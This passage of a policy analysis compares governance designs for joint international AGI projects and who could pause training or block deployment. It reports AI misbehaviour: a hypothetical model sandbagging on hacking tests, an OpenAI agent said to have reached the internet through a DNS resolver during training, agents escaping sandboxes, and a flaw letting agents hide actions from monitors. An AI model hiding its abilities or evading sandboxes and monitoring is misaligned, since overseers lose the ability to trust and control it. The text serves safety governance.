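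One LessWrong reader thought the model could not work because President Trump had made American guarantees worthless. Bostrom replied that international investors still want American assets and that yields on 30-year US government bonds are not especially high by historical standards. This is decent evidence that investors expect repayment, but much weaker evidence about whether the United States would let foreigners outvote it on a strategic technology, because bondholders don't ask for control.

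### The criticisms on LessWrong

Several readers thought the model added too little to the present situation, and one asked whether it simply meant letting companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that governments would regulate the companies, or perhaps enter a partnership with them, instead of running a project themselves. His paper doesn't discuss what the regulation should contain, since every model would need some. That omission is fair, but regulation matters more here than in a joint project because it is the only part of the model that could reliably stop a training run.

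Another reader objected that buying shares is an arbitrary way to decide who controls a powerful technology, since it rewards wealth rather than wisdom or concern for others. Bostrom accepts in the paper that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He answers that they would probably have even less under a US national project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. This again compares his model with the least inclusive alternatives. Intelsat for AGI would at least give equity to countries in good standing without requiring them to buy it.

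The reader who had declined to invest in Anthropic disliked the idea of a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in this reader's view had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom favoured a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. He suggested that governments could tax the largest fortunes more, for instance with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion. Such a tax would redistribute money without changing who holds the votes. Another reader proposed diluting the existing owners' shares, which would address control more directly.

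Readers also pointed out that nothing in the model specifically addresses a company using AGI to seize power, or an AI seizing power by itself. Bostrom replied that all the models share the risk of an AI seizing power, and that his at least has a dual veto, while in a Manhattan Project only the government can refuse. He said the government could also watch companies closely for signs of a power grab, and that government laboratories might attempt one too.

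A member of MIRI's technical governance team disagreed that every plan has this weakness, arguing that an agreement to halt AI development would prevent anyone from building such an AI. Bostrom accepts that his model would not suit people who want to stop AGI altogether. Another weakness, which his reply leaves out, is that the dual veto works only if the company and the government remain independent of each other. The close connection he recommends for fast-moving situations would make it easier for them to seize power together.

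### When the host government orders deployment

Suppose foreign investors own 60 per cent of AGI Corp, every share has one vote, and most of these investors think the company's latest model is unsafe. The US government orders the company to deploy the model for national security reasons.

Foreign investors might never hold an effective majority. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, can block them from buying a controlling stake, cap their ownership, or restrict their votes and access to information. The United States would have to give up or relax these powers to allow such a majority.

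Because each country is limited to 20 per cent, the foreign shares would have to come from at least three countries. If there were exactly three, all three would need to vote together to outvote the Americans. If investors from one of them sided with the Americans, together they would have 60 votes and the other two countries 40.

Even if the foreign investors stayed united and elected a board that refused to deploy the model, the company would have to obey American law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already force companies to disclose their capabilities and to accept and prioritise its orders. A court might have to decide whether the Act covers a model the company considers unsafe, and Congress could pass a new law if the government lost. The foreign majority could therefore make the government defend its order in public and delay deployment, but probably couldn't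 prevent it.

Foreign governments might have better options if AGI Corp had placed some of its data centres on their territory. They could seize the machines as a last resort, or use remote kill switches if the United States had accepted them. But these options would not depend on owning shares, so a country with 20 per cent of the shares might have neither a data centre nor a key to the kill switches.

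Shareholders' votes would be a stronger check if the US government had no strong opinion. A 60 per cent majority could then replace reckless directors and make the company delay a release, even if American shareholders objected. The main doubt is whether investors would want to, since most would have bought the shares to make money and a delay would cost them some of it.

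## Two drafts that define a safety authority in detail

None of the joint projects described so far has a safety body with a clear power to stop a training run. The MAGIC proposal names no judge, the powers of the commission above GUARD are undecided, and Intelsat for AGI has no standing safety body. Two other texts define a safety authority in much more detail, although neither proposes a joint project. One concerns an AGI project that the US government would run alone, and the other is a draft treaty that would temporarily bar every state from building superintelligence.

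### An expert board for a US project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of developing AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether government control is likely or desirable, and asks only how to make it less dangerous.

Her most important proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts, created by an act of Congress, whose decisions would bind the project. She wants to avoid repeating the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the US president on nuclear energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore their advice.

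One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety. But the Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations, so the AGI board would be closer in power to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

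Finding experts would be harder than in nuclear safety because the field has not settled what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would recruit members from independent safety organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and from among people who test defence technology. This board would probably be more cautious than one drawn from AI researchers in general, and officials who wanted to move faster would call it biased.

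The board would mainly decide whether the project may train a large model at a new compute threshold, and which kinds of research a finished model may do inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests votes at these checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the long first stage of training
- before post-training, which refines the model
- before internal deployment, which the board could approve for some purposes and not others
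- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. The project continues only if a supermajority of the board agrees. MAGIC has a similar default, but here a named body judges the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the rule to cause pauses.

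The checkpoints include internal deployment as a separate decision, unlike the list of major decisions in Intelsat for AGI. They omit release to outside users, but the list of checkpoints is only illustrative and a drafter could add it.

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the size of the board or of the supermajority. On a five-member board, a supermajority would be at least four, so any two members could block a run. With the limit of three seats per party, the president's party could not approve a run by itself. But if two seats were empty and the rule were two thirds of the sitting members, two members from the president's party could approve one. The proposal also has no rule for removing members, and a president who could dismiss them at will could replace anyone who voted no.

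### Pausing and resuming

Any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The employee would tell a designated contact, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. For example, the employee might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. The board would make the final decision. Resuming the run would require a new safety case and a supermajority vote, so two members of a five-member board could keep it stopped.

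Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is weakest before a concern reaches the board. She wants staff to resolve concerns at a lower level where they can, but she doesn't specify who decides that a threat is not credible. A manager under pressure to meet a deadline might end the pause before the board hears about the concern.

She also considers the risk that an employee uses a pause for sabotage. The project could let staff request a pause but not start one, but a review might come too late if an AI can improve itself within hours. She thinks requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond an hour would limit the damage from sabotage. This seems reasonable, since an hour of idle chips is a small loss compared with the accident a pause might prevent.

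The president could also halt a run alone, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The order would have to go through the same contact, because the data centres would have no outside network connection. The proposal doesn't specify whether the board could resume a run the president had stopped. The board judges only technical safety, so it would be poorly suited to decide that a diplomatic crisis was over.

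Staff with less urgent concerns would use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people from outside the employee's chain of command, perhaps internal auditors, would try to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. The employee could stay anonymous, have a representative speak for them, and appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't name the body that would hear the appeal, so a dissent might never reach the board. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board directly.

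### A discovery during training

Suppose that halfway through a run, researchers find a method that gets the same capability from a tenth of the computation. Existing limits would then allow much more dangerous models than the drafters intended.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the technical teams act first. They must report whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as raw computation, rises by a set factor. She cites as precedents company policies that require new tests after a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase. A tenfold gain exceeds all of these thresholds, so it would require a report without a rule change. An engineer who thinks the danger is urgent can stop the run before writing the report.

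The board can then demand more frequent reports by a simple majority of three votes out of five. If someone has stopped the run, it stays stopped until four members accept a safety case. Nobody outside the board has an explicit power to overrule it, although Congress could change the law.

But Hastings-Woodhouse treats every change to reporting requirements as low-risk and reversible, so three members could also make reports less frequent. The board might then learn too little to use its stronger powers. It would be safer to let a simple majority tighten the requirements but only a supermajority loosen them.

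### A treaty with two governments above the experts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 as an example of what states could sign. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

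An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could recall him or her earlier. The Council could make its own decisions, such as adopting a budget, only if all its members agreed. Each member could also veto any decision of the technical body.

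In the case of the discovery, the Director-General can cut the limit immediately, say from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, if waiting would be a security risk. A run already above the new limit would presumably have to stop. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval. If either the United States or China refuses, the limit returns to 10^24.

The draft doesn't make clear whether a Council member could cancel an emergency change before its thirty days are up. One clause gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, while another keeps emergency changes in force for thirty days. If the veto applies from the start, the less cautious government could end the change at any time. The draft also doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31, which would make the Council's approval almost meaningless.

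Routine changes seem to be better protected than emergency ones. The technical body can alter many definitions and methods itself, and these changes apparently stand unless a Council member vetoes them. An emergency change lapses unless every member approves it, so a single government would end it by failing to respond.

Even under the old limit, any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the draft doesn't restrict their reasons for refusing. If China let the tighter limit lapse, American inspectors could still refuse each new run above 10^23 FLOP, but they could not withdraw approvals they had already given.

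The technical body can also order a pause in any of those runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and the pause lasts until the body judges that the run can safely continue. However, one Council member can veto this order too. Either government can therefore prevent a run from starting, and either can apparently keep one going in its own laboratories against the experts' advice.

### Objections to the board and the veto

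Hastings-Woodhouse herself raises the main objection to her board, which is that a few unelected experts would control the most important decisions of perhaps the most powerful project in the world. She answers that the board should judge only whether training or using a model is technically safe. It could order a halt, but elected leaders and their officials would decide what to do next, for example whether to negotiate with China. She adds that a handful of companies already hold similar power, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her report.

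This answer is fairly good, because a board that can only refuse or permit has little ability to seize control. However, Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of falling behind a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts, even if the members don't intend it. A worse problem is that the board does not constrain what the president does with a model it has approved, so it protects against accidents much better than against abuse of power.

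The veto in the treaty has the opposite weakness, since one government can undo an expert decision for reasons unrelated to safety. The MIRI team defends it mainly on political grounds, arguing that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their interests. It adds that the technical body can still act fast, and that a veto can stop overzealous officials from imposing pointless restrictions on the public.

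The drafters also argue that consensus makes the agreement hard to weaken, because neither country can relax the limits alone. This is true of the original limits, but an emergency reduction lapses unless both countries support it. The difference could matter a great deal, because better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit here, as they would MAGIC's. The draft cites an estimate that puts this effect at about threefold each year. The treaty would restrict research to slow this trend, but some research might evade the restrictions.

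A Council member could also use its veto to protect itself. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site (a "challenge inspection"), and presumably also before it can find that a state has broken the agreement. The United States or China could therefore block both, which is the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish. To compensate, each country would run its own verification, and the technical body could not withhold information from either. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes, without the Council's prior approval. The drafters think that stating this openly will deter cheating. But the provision also means that a deadlock between two nuclear powers could end in one attacking the other's data centres.

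Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. The drafters accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards, but a Council of two does little to spread control among states.

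### What a joint project could borrow

Several of these provisions would work in a joint project after some changes.

| Provision | Source | What a joint project would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert board with binding power | Hastings-Woodhouse | A treaty creates the board, and a limit on seats per country replaces the limit per party |
| Pause by any technical employee | Hastings-Woodhouse | The right covers staff from every member state |
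| Halt by the president | Hastings-Woodhouse | Members agree which leaders have this power and when a halt ends |
| Emergency limit for thirty days | Draft treaty | The limit stays unless members vote to overturn it |
| Written approval from inspectors on site | Draft treaty | Approval expires at each checkpoint, so that it also covers runs under way |

The limit on seats matters most if some members pay much more than others. In the earlier example of a nine-expert commission above GUARD, A needed only four appointees to veto every run. A cap of three seats per country would prevent any government from blocking or approving a run through its own nationals alone. A rule against taking instructions, like CERN's for its Director-General, would also help.

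The treaty's veto would be much harder to transfer. It gives each Council member a veto, so a project with nine founders would have nine vetoes instead of two. The drafters want a small Council because each additional member makes changes harder. In the four-member project described earlier, D holds only a tenth of the votes, but under the treaty's rule it could end an emergency limit on day 31 by withholding its consent.

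A better rule would keep the tighter limit in force unless members holding two thirds of the votes overturned it. A could then overturn it with B or C, but not alone or with D. The experts' decision would survive a deadlock, and the members could still correct a serious mistake. The limit could also expire after a year unless the board renewed it with fresh evidence, to address the worry about overzealous officials.

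Employees would need more protection than American law can give them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that existing whistleblower laws may not cover dissent channels even for US staff, and she proposes extending them. An engineer on loan from another country might fear her own government as much as the project's managers. The draft treaty would go further by cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and obliging its parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

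A joint project could not build AGI while obeying the treaty's ban. The draft lets the Director-General permit larger runs for activities he or she considers safe, unless a Council member vetoes them, but its examples are safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It also mentions a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. If states exempted such a project, the general ban would no longer restrain it, so its limits should come from a body like Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

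## One dispute under every design

Suppose a joint project has five members. A, the largest, pays half the costs, and the other four pay an eighth each. Halfway through a training run, the safety staff find that the model does badly on a test of hacking skills, but far better after a little retraining that should not have taught it anything new. The model was probably hiding some of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A wants to finish the run and deploy the model. The four smaller members and the safety staff want to stop.

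This finding casts doubt on every other test. If the model can hide its hacking skills, a reassuring result on a test of weapons knowledge is weaker evidence too. Monitoring the model more closely may not remove the doubt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that monitors work better on a model that writes out its intention to cheat than on one that leaves it out of its reasoning.

A could argue that nobody has shown any harm and that the staff need the finished model to study the problem. It could even argue for release, since Hausenloy and colleagues observe that some abilities of current models become evident only after millions of people have used them. The other four would answer that the risk of undiscovered abilities is a good reason to withhold the model.

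### If the largest member wants to continue

The **Frontier AI Collaborative** proposal doesn't specify how this dispute would be resolved, because it contains no board, voting rule, veto or default. If the Collaborative had commissioned the model from a company, the company's management would decide whether to finish the training run, subject to its contract and the law.

The four members have their best argument under **MAGIC**. It could abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities, and it would stop building if a model were "not proven safe". A model that seems to hide its abilities could hardly pass that test, so the run should stop, however much A has paid. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would apply the test, so A could insist that the proof was still to come. They mention a monitoring agency that would check that developers follow the best safety techniques, but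 don't specify whether it would monitor MAGIC itself or whether it could stop a run.

Under GUARD, staff could take their results to the safety commission outside the research unit. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* does not say whether the commission could stop GUARD, how it would vote, or what would happen if its members could not agree.

In the **allied partnership**, A is the United States, and it decides alone. The four allies may learn of the test results and comment on them, but cannot block the run or the deployment. They can threaten to leave, but that would do little to a run already half finished. Deploying this model would contradict the proposal's definition of a safe project, but the proposal gives nobody else the power to enforce that definition.

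**Open Global Investment** has shareholders instead of member states, so here A is the company's host government and the other four are countries whose investors own shares. If management, like A, wants to continue the run, it continues. The other four governments can ban the finished model at home, and their investors can try to replace the directors, but neither would stop the run quickly. A could order an immediate stop but doesn't want one.

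Under the **CERN blueprint**, the four can probably block a release but may be unable to stop the run. The blueprint does not fix the vote shares or every threshold. If half of the votes are split equally among members and half by investment, A has 35 of 100 votes and the other four have 65. An important release needs a weighted supermajority, so A cannot approve one alone. The blueprint does not specify which rule applies to stopping a run. If ordering a stop also needs a supermajority of two thirds, the four are less than two votes short, and a run that the governments have already approved continues. If an ordinary majority is enough, they win easily. The blueprint also does not specify whether such a vote would bind the Executive Director. The Executive Director could stop the run without any vote, so the safety staff would do best to go to the Executive Director first.

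The result depends heavily on the mix of votes. If the members shared 56 per cent of the votes equally, instead of 50 per cent, the four would just reach two thirds. Governments negotiating the shares would probably be thinking about a budget rather than a dispute like this one, and they could decide its outcome without noticing.

**Intelsat for AGI** has nine founders. This example assumes that the four objectors are founders and that the other four founders side with the United States. Training runs are not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States can continue this one with its 52 per cent of the votes. Deployment is on the list, and the proposal's summary requires six of the nine founders to approve it. The United States and its supporters number only five, so the objectors can block it. The draft treaty leaves out the founder requirement, so under it the United States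 could deploy the model with enough votes from elsewhere, or possibly alone.

The objecting leaders would also have access to the kill switches, although Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one did so in this dispute, the United States would probably consider it a breach of the agreement, and the draft treaty has no procedure for deciding who is right.

The safety staff have the best evidence in all seven cases, but no design makes their objection binding. Under the CERN blueprint, the Scaling and Deployment Board could at least take their objection to the governments. Under the other designs, the staff depend on someone with authority choosing to listen to them.

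### If the largest member wants to stop

Now suppose A finds the test result alarming, while the other four think the staff have misread it and want to finish the run. The evidence and the staff's objection are the same as before.

The outcome reverses under the allied partnership, Intelsat for AGI and Open Global Investment, where the run continued when A wanted it to and now stops. In the partnership, the US government orders a stop. In Intelsat for AGI, the United States passes one by ordinary majority. In Open Global Investment, the host government orders the company to stop, and the foreign shareholders cannot overrule it. Under these designs, whether the run continues depends on A's view of the evidence, and the other four can affect the outcome only by persuading A.

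Under MAGIC, the outcome should stay the same, because its rule depends on the proof of safety, not on who objects. This advantage holds only if someone other than the members judges the proof. If a majority of governments judged it, the four could approve the run over A's objection even if the evidence of safety were weak.

Under the CERN blueprint, if a stop needs two thirds of the votes, neither the four nor A, with only 35 votes, can order one. The run therefore continues in both cases unless the Executive Director intervenes. If an ordinary majority is enough, the four get their way both times.

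The outcome changes much less for release than for training. Under the CERN blueprint, with half of the votes shared equally, A can block a release because the other four members hold just under two thirds of the votes. In Intelsat for AGI, the United States can block a release under either version of the rule. So in both designs, either A or the four smaller members can keep the model from outside users when they are the cautious side, provided that the founder requirement applies in Intelsat for AGI. This is desirable in a rule about a possibly dangerous model. No design, except perhaps MAGIC, lets either side block the training run itself in this way.

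The Collaborative and GUARD leave this case unsettled, as they did the first. If a company were training the Collaborative's model in A's territory, A could presumably stop the training under its own legislation, but that power would not come from the Collaborative.

### What each design specifies

In the table, "stated" means the proposal contains a rule or names who decides. "Implied" means the answer follows from another rule or from the vote shares. "Absent" means the proposal gives no answer. The MAGIC row covers the original paper, and the GUARD row covers the executive summary of *A Narrow Path*.

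| Design | Votes | Vetoes | Approval of training | Approval of deployment | Power to pause | Safety authority | Default outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MAGIC | Absent | Absent | Absent: a test but no judge | Absent: a test but no judge | Absent: a method but nobody to use it | Absent | Stated: stop unless proven safe |
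| GUARD | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied: the outside commission | Absent |
| Allied partnership | Stated: none for allies | Stated: none for allies | Implied: US government | Implied: US government | Implied: US government | Absent | Implied: the run continues |
| CERN blueprint | Stated: partly by investment | Implied: blocking minorities | Stated: governments, if "significant" | Stated: governments, if "significant" | Implied: Executive Director | Absent: experts only advise | Implied: the run continues, a release waits |
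| Intelsat for AGI | Stated: by equity, 52% for the US | Implied: the US; four founders on major decisions | Implied: the US, by majority | Stated: two thirds | Implied: the US, or a kill switch | Absent | Implied: the run continues, a release waits |
| Open Global Investment | Stated: by shares | Stated: company and host government | Implied: management | Stated: management | Stated: host government | Implied: host government | Implied: the run continues |

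Twenty-two of the 49 cells are "absent", and 19 of those belong to the Collaborative, MAGIC and GUARD. The other four proposals answer many more questions, but often indirectly. For example, a government would have to infer that Intelsat for AGI lets the United States continue any training run alone. *Taking control* would fill part of one more cell, since it names who must have evidence of safety before MAGIC builds a powerful system.

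A proposal marked "absent" is not always worse than one marked "stated". The allied partnership clearly states that allies have no vote, which is useful to know but gives them no protection. An ally might reasonably prefer a vague proposal that it could still improve in negotiations.

### Deployment comes before pausing

Three designs specify who approves deployment, but only Open Global Investment specifies who can order a pause, and it gives that power to a government outside the company. The designs may cover pausing less fully partly because they draw on institutions that mostly decided what to build, buy or launch.

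In the dispute, the four smaller members would therefore have the most power at the vote on release, which is too late. They would probably win that vote under the CERN blueprint or the summary of Intelsat for AGI, but a model can cause trouble before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI found this in September 2026, when an agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training.

The deployment rules may also not cover use of the model inside the project. OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Intelsat for AGI does not make this distinction, and under the CERN blueprint "dissemination" might not include internal use. A could therefore lose the vote on release and still use the model for the project's own research. Internal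 use is arguably more dangerous than release if the model may be hiding its abilities, because the model could work on the code and tests that staff use to check it.

#### Blocking the largest member

Whether the others can stop A depends mostly on which decision is in dispute. They can block a release under the CERN blueprint, and under Intelsat for AGI if the founder requirement applies. They have no reliable way to stop a training run in any design with a working decision rule. In the allied partnership they can only make continuing less attractive to A, and in Open Global Investment foreign shareholders can at best cause delay.

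Even a block on release may only delay it. A could propose the release again each month, perhaps after offering one of the four better access to the model, and all four would have to vote against it every time to keep it blocked. A rule requiring new safety evidence before a rejected release could be proposed again would help, but neither proposal includes one.

Even if the four managed to halt the run, the stop would be hard to sustain, because A would have to accept idle chips and a large loss on its investment and would have good reason to press for a restart. Of the seven designs, only MAGIC requires any particular evidence for restarting; it would wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs". The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a US project would require a new safety case and a supermajority before a restart.

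#### Experts and governments

None of the designs clearly gives experts a binding power that is separate from the votes of states or shareholders. GUARD comes closest in structure because its commission is outside the research unit, but the commission's powers are undefined. The CERN blueprint's two expert boards only advise. Intelsat for AGI has a committee to decide when the project has reached AGI but none to decide whether a model is safe, though the safety decision seems more important to this dispute.

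There is a fair argument for keeping experts in an advisory role. The evidence in this case is ambiguous, and stopping a run could cost billions and help a rival outside the project. Elected governments may be the right bodies to weigh those consequences. But they cannot do that well if they also decide what the test results mean, since a government that wants to continue will be tempted to interpret them generously. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests having experts judge safety and elected leaders decide what to do next, which would avoid this problem.

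The experts would have to judge whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, as OpenAI's explanation of its September pause illustrates. In a passage quoted by Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company says its safety case relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any successful attempt. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, so OpenAI stopped the run without first having to establish that the model had done any damage. Similarly, the safety case in the dispute would rely on tests revealing what the model can do. Evidence of sandbagging undermines that assumption, whatever A thinks about the model's intentions.

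### How fast OpenAI stopped

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up the addresses of websites, could reach the public internet. It used the resolver to send questions to an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

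The stop took less than three hours, which is fast for an organisation but much slower than OpenAI had aimed for. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it adopted a rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that rule applied here, the stop came about two hours late. The delay is a warning to treaty drafters that even a default of stopping needs someone who knows it is their job to enforce it.

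The company then widened the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had apparently decided this by 25 September, the date of the updated report on the incident. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026).

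The start of the pause is slightly unclear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI seems to be counting from the day it stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have been a few days shorter.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own AI agents attack its defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. The company fixed the flaws before resuming training, but decided never to resume training the model that had caused the incident. That decision would be much harder to agree on if five governments had paid for the model.

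#### The same incident before a board of states

A board of states could not have made the first decision in time. The incident happened on a Sunday, so under Gavi's rule of two business days' notice for an urgent meeting, the board would have met on about Wednesday, roughly three days after OpenAI stopped the run. A decision without a meeting would have taken longer, because Gavi gives members at least eight business days to reply. They would have had until 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

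The board would have done better on the second decision. OpenAI took up to five days to widen the pause, so governments that met on the Wednesday could have acted as fast if they had agreed quickly.

A formal waiting period would have made things worse. Early Intelsat lowered its voting threshold if members had not agreed within 60 days, and 60 days from the incident would have ended on 19 November. Suppose A wanted to continue and the other four lacked the votes to order a stop under the higher threshold. If the default was to continue, the run could have gone on for up to 60 days with a known hole in its defences. If the default was to stop, the run would have stayed stopped for seven weeks longer than OpenAI's did, even if the staff had fixed the problem in 11 days. Most members could probably accept the long stop, although it would be expensive, but letting the run continue would defeat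 the purpose of having a vote.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, because OpenAI had an easy case. It could see from its logs what the agent had done, and it described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. Its managers also didn't need anyone else's consent. Evidence of hidden abilities would be more ambiguous, and even people within a single company might argue about it for days.

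OpenAI's speed also had a drawback, because the company itself decided that its defences were good enough to resume. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier that year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A board of states would be slower to restart a run, but it could use the extra time to have someone outside the laboratory check such repairs. A few weeks' delay in restarting is tolerable, as long as the staff can stop the run on the Sunday.
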